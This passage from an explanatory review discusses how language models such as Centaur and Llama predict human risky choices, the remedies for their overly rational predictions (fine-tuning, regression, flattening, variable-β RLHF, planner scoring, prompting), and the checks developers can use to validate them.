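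Binz and Schulz tested whether a bias carries over to a new task. They fitted the regression to choices13k and to a game in which people learn the payoffs of two slot machines by playing them. They then applied it to a third experiment, where people chose between an option with stated odds and one they knew only from past outcomes. People relied mostly on the option with stated odds. The original LLaMA gave the two options equal weight and predicted people's choices worse than chance, while the fitted version favoured the option with stated odds, as people do.

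Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, repeated this on a much larger scale. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They adjusted only newly added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model. The table converts the reported errors into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what people did.

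| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | – |

The gains extend beyond the training experiments, and models much smaller than Centaur may be enough to achieve them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained several families of models in a similar way and tested them on other experiments. On a new loss aversion task, a model with 14 billion parameters did about as well as Centaur, and both did clearly better than guessing.

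### What Centaur may have learned

Critics question how Centaur makes its predictions. In most of these tests, it sees a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, and people often repeat their choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beats specialized models on some tasks even without a description of them, but does worse than those models on others when it cannot see the earlier choices.

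Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted everything except the person's past key presses, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. It beat them on all four when the instructions were missing, and also when the prompt included a false instruction to always press J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The result with key presses alone is good evidence of a shortcut, but the false instruction is a weaker test. The transcript showed the person pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also predicted best with the original text, so it makes some use of the task description.

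A model can predict people's choices well one at a time and still behave unlike a person when it makes its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a rule that repeats the last choice. It predicts most of a person's choices correctly, but when it plays by itself, it stays with the same slot machine even after another becomes better. They found a similar weakness in Centaur. It predicted choices in such a game better than the original Llama, but in some runs where it made its own choices, it never switched machines. The choices it predicted in that game came from a simple learning formula, not from people, but Centaur also failed to reproduce human behaviour in two other tasks. One was the slot-machine game from its training data, where Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and total rewards, so the two teams'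 results conflict.

Centaur still does worse than people on some tasks and better on others. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made substantially more mistakes than people. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that it can also recall far more digits than a person can, which is the kind of excessive accuracy that training on human data should remove.

Better prediction also does not guarantee better goal inference. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a person repeating their last action, whether they want wine or a pear. Its predictions could be excellent, but it could not infer the goal from that action, because the action is equally likely under both goals. The results above concern predicted and simulated choices, so they don't show whether Centaur would infer goals better than the original Llama.

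### A small model trained on arithmetic

Human-like biases may not require a model that has read about people. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of the kind needed to calculate expected values. They drew the probabilities and amounts from distributions that resemble those in everyday life. As in the LLaMA experiment, they then fitted a regression from the model's internal numbers to human choices. These are the shares of the variation in choices13k that different predictors explained, on problems without feedback:

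| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B's own answers | 14.2% |
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic model, trained on sums without answers | 61.4% |
| Llama-3-70B's internal numbers, with a regression | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic model, trained on full sums | 70.8% |
| Neural network trained directly on the choices | 82.7% |

The two Llama rows matter most to developers. Llama's internal numbers contained much of the information needed to predict people's choices, but its answers did not reflect it. A regression fitted to human choices could extract that information without changing the model.

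The regression on the arithmetic model had an advantage over prospect theory because it could use 960 numbers per problem, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. The measure of fit corrects for this only in part. Even the version of the model that was never given a correct answer beat prospect theory, so learning to calculate expected values explains only some of the result.

Zhu and colleagues found that the arithmetic model's internal numbers distort probabilities along nearly the same curve that Tversky and Kahneman measured in people (γ of 0.58, compared with 0.61). Loss aversion was weaker, at 1.4 compared with 2.25. This method can therefore supply a missing bias, but the regression still needs data on human choices, and a developer would need to test it again on each new kind of decision.

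### Flattening the predictions

An easier remedy is to pull every prediction towards 50%, which is the same as lowering β. Suppose a model with β = 3 predicts that 95% of people will take the $10 gamble over the sure $4. Dividing β by 3 lowers the prediction to 73%. If 73% of people do take the gamble, the new prediction is correct.

If only 30% of people choose the option to which the model assigns the higher value, lowering β cannot correct the prediction, because even dividing β by 1,000 leaves the prediction just over 50%. To predict 30%, the model needs a term for people's preference for certain outcomes.

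A correction can lower the average error without improving predictions of which option most people choose. GPT-4o's predicted percentages for choices13k had a mean squared error of 0.128. Based on the spreads and correlation estimated earlier, keeping only 29% of each prediction's distance from 50% would reduce that error to about 0.028, close to BEAST's 0.025. But GPT-4o would still predict the wrong majority on exactly the same problems.

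### A different β for each comparison

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. A reward model learns a score for each answer that explains those comparisons, usually with the Boltzmann formula and a single β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate β for each comparison:

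β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's preference. The threshold θ sets where β starts to fall substantially, and k sets how steeply. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.953 for a comparison with D = 0.2 and 0.047 for one with D = 0.8.

The estimate of β depends on the answer the person preferred, not just on the question. Many people judge that an outspoken philosophy graduate is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Someone who avoids this mistake keeps a high β, so the reward model can still learn from their answers to questions that mislead most people.

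Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated biased preferences, rather than collecting them from people, by marking the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. A small model trained with the variable β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Training on the same preferences with a fixed β reduced accuracy to about 1.8%, whatever value was used.

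When two answers start with equal scores, each comparison pushes the scores toward the answer it favors, with a strength proportional to its β. If β is the same for every comparison, three biased comparisons always outweigh one correct comparison. But with the values above, the three biased comparisons have a combined strength of 0.14 and the correct one has a strength of 0.953, so the correct answer wins.

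Unlike flattening, this method can reverse a biased majority, but the correction depends on the judge detecting the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one point. The method also needs some comparisons that favour the correct answer, because lowering β weakens the effect of biased comparisons but cannot reverse it.

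The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where many psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is convincing for the bank teller, where one answer is mathematically impossible, but much less so for the person who takes the $4, who may simply dislike risk. A judge that treats expected value as the correct answer would discount that person's choices and reintroduce the original error.

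### Letting another model score the actions

A language model can also generate guesses about what someone wants, while an explicit model of human behaviour scores how well each guess fits the person's actions. The likelihood in Bayes' rule then comes from the explicit model, not from the language model's own expectations about people.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built such a system for robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. A model that handles images and text proposes possible intentions, written as short programs. A planner works out how a noisily rational person would carry out each intention, with one β for the choice of strategy and another for the details of the movement. The planner then scores the proposals against the demonstrations, and the model uses the scores to suggest better ones.

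The planner also compares what the person did with what they could have done instead. If someone keeps a mug upright while carrying it to a coaster, they may only want it on the coaster, or they may also want it upright. Most of the easy ways to move a mug would tilt it, so the demonstration suggests that the person also wants it upright.

In a simulated world with simple shapes, the system completed 59% of spatial tasks in new layouts after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a version that relied on the language model's own reasoning. On a real robot's four longer tasks, removing the planner's scores cut the success rate from 57% to 10%. Success here meant that the planned behaviour was right, whether or not the robot dropped anything.

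Here, assuming that people are roughly rational improved the inferences. The demonstrators were showing the robot a task, so they had little reason to act against their goals. The planner's two β values allow for inefficient strategies and clumsy movements, but the planner would make wrong inferences about a demonstrator with a false belief unless its designers accounted for false beliefs. It also cannot select an intention that the language model never proposes.

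Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, show how to build a memory limit into a model of a person. Their simulated users see an object in one room and must remember it to choose the correct exit from a maze. At each step, a user may forget the object, with a probability that differs from user to user. Moderately forgetful users learn to look at the object for longer, and more forgetful ones go back to check it again. Going back is a sensible response to a poor memory, but an observer who allowed only for random error would see it as a mistake.

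The observer watched the users move and estimated how forgetful each one was on a scale from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, its average error was less than 0.01. A simulated assistant then left users with good memories alone, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told the most forgetful ones directly where to go.

The conditions were favourable, because the observer was given the maze, the users' goal and exactly how memories fade, and had to estimate only the rate. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a limit on memory, but not that it can recover an unknown goal from a real person's behaviour. Chan and colleagues' simulations give some reason for optimism, since giving the observer the type of bias often helped even without its strength. A forgetful planner could replace the standard one in a system like Rational Inverse Reasoning, but developers would first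 have to know which limits matter for the task.

### Changing the prompt

Prompting is the easiest remedy to try, but it is also the least reliable. When GPT-4o was asked for percentages, its predictions were still far too extreme. Telling it that a monkey was choosing moved the predictions it made after reasoning somewhat closer to people's choices.

A prompt has produced human errors only if the mistakes fall on the problems where people make them, so a lower score alone is not enough evidence. The monkey prompt meets this condition to some extent, but Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils with randomly flipped answers do not.

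A prompt can also produce the right change in behaviour for the wrong reason. In Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment, presenting a purchase as a treat moved the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but their sensitivity to price and to quality usually didn't both change as predicted. In 12% of the combinations of model and prompt, both changed in the wrong direction. The experiment tested the models' own choices, but the problem also applies to their predictions of people, because a prompt that makes those predictions accurate at one pair of prices may fail when the prices change.

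More elaborate methods do not necessarily solve the problem. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports that nearly all the advanced approaches it tested failed to reproduce the distribution of people's answers in the money request game.

### A check before use

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the first check is to compare predicted and observed choice frequencies on human data not used in the correction. The test data should include new kinds of problems as well as new people. If the assistant won't know users' past choices, the test should leave them out too.

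For choices between a sure amount and a gamble, the developer can fit a line to the log-odds of taking the gamble, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

A perfect model has a = 0 and b = 1. If the model is only overconfident, b is below 1. In the example where people have a β of 1 and the model assumes 3, b is one third. If people are drawn to certainty and the model ignores this, a is negative. To estimate a and b separately, the developer needs problems with a wide range of predictions, and enough people answering each one. If 70% of people would take the $4, a sample of 15 gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, while a sample of 320 reduces it to about five.

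The second check is whether the model recovers preferences that the experimenters already know because they created them by paying people. For example, they could promise half the participants an extra $2 whenever they choose the option labeled Blue, and promise the others nothing. Everyone then chooses between a sure amount and a gamble, with Blue sometimes the sure amount and sometimes the gamble. The language model is given only the choices and the payoffs printed on the options, and estimates the probability that each person was promised the bonus. If it misinterprets a preference for sure amounts as a preference for Blue, it will give high probabilities to people who were promised nothing.

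The developer should compare these estimates with those of two simple observers, one that always answers 50% and one that is noisily rational with a fitted β. A model that does worse than the first would be more accurate if it ignored the choices. But payments cannot create every kind of preference. To find out whether someone who takes the $4 truly dislikes risk, the experimenters could explain the odds, show the person the likely results of each policy over many choices, and ask whether they want to change their answer.

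Both checks need to use the same prompt and form of reasoning as the finished product, because either can change how rationally the model predicts people will act.
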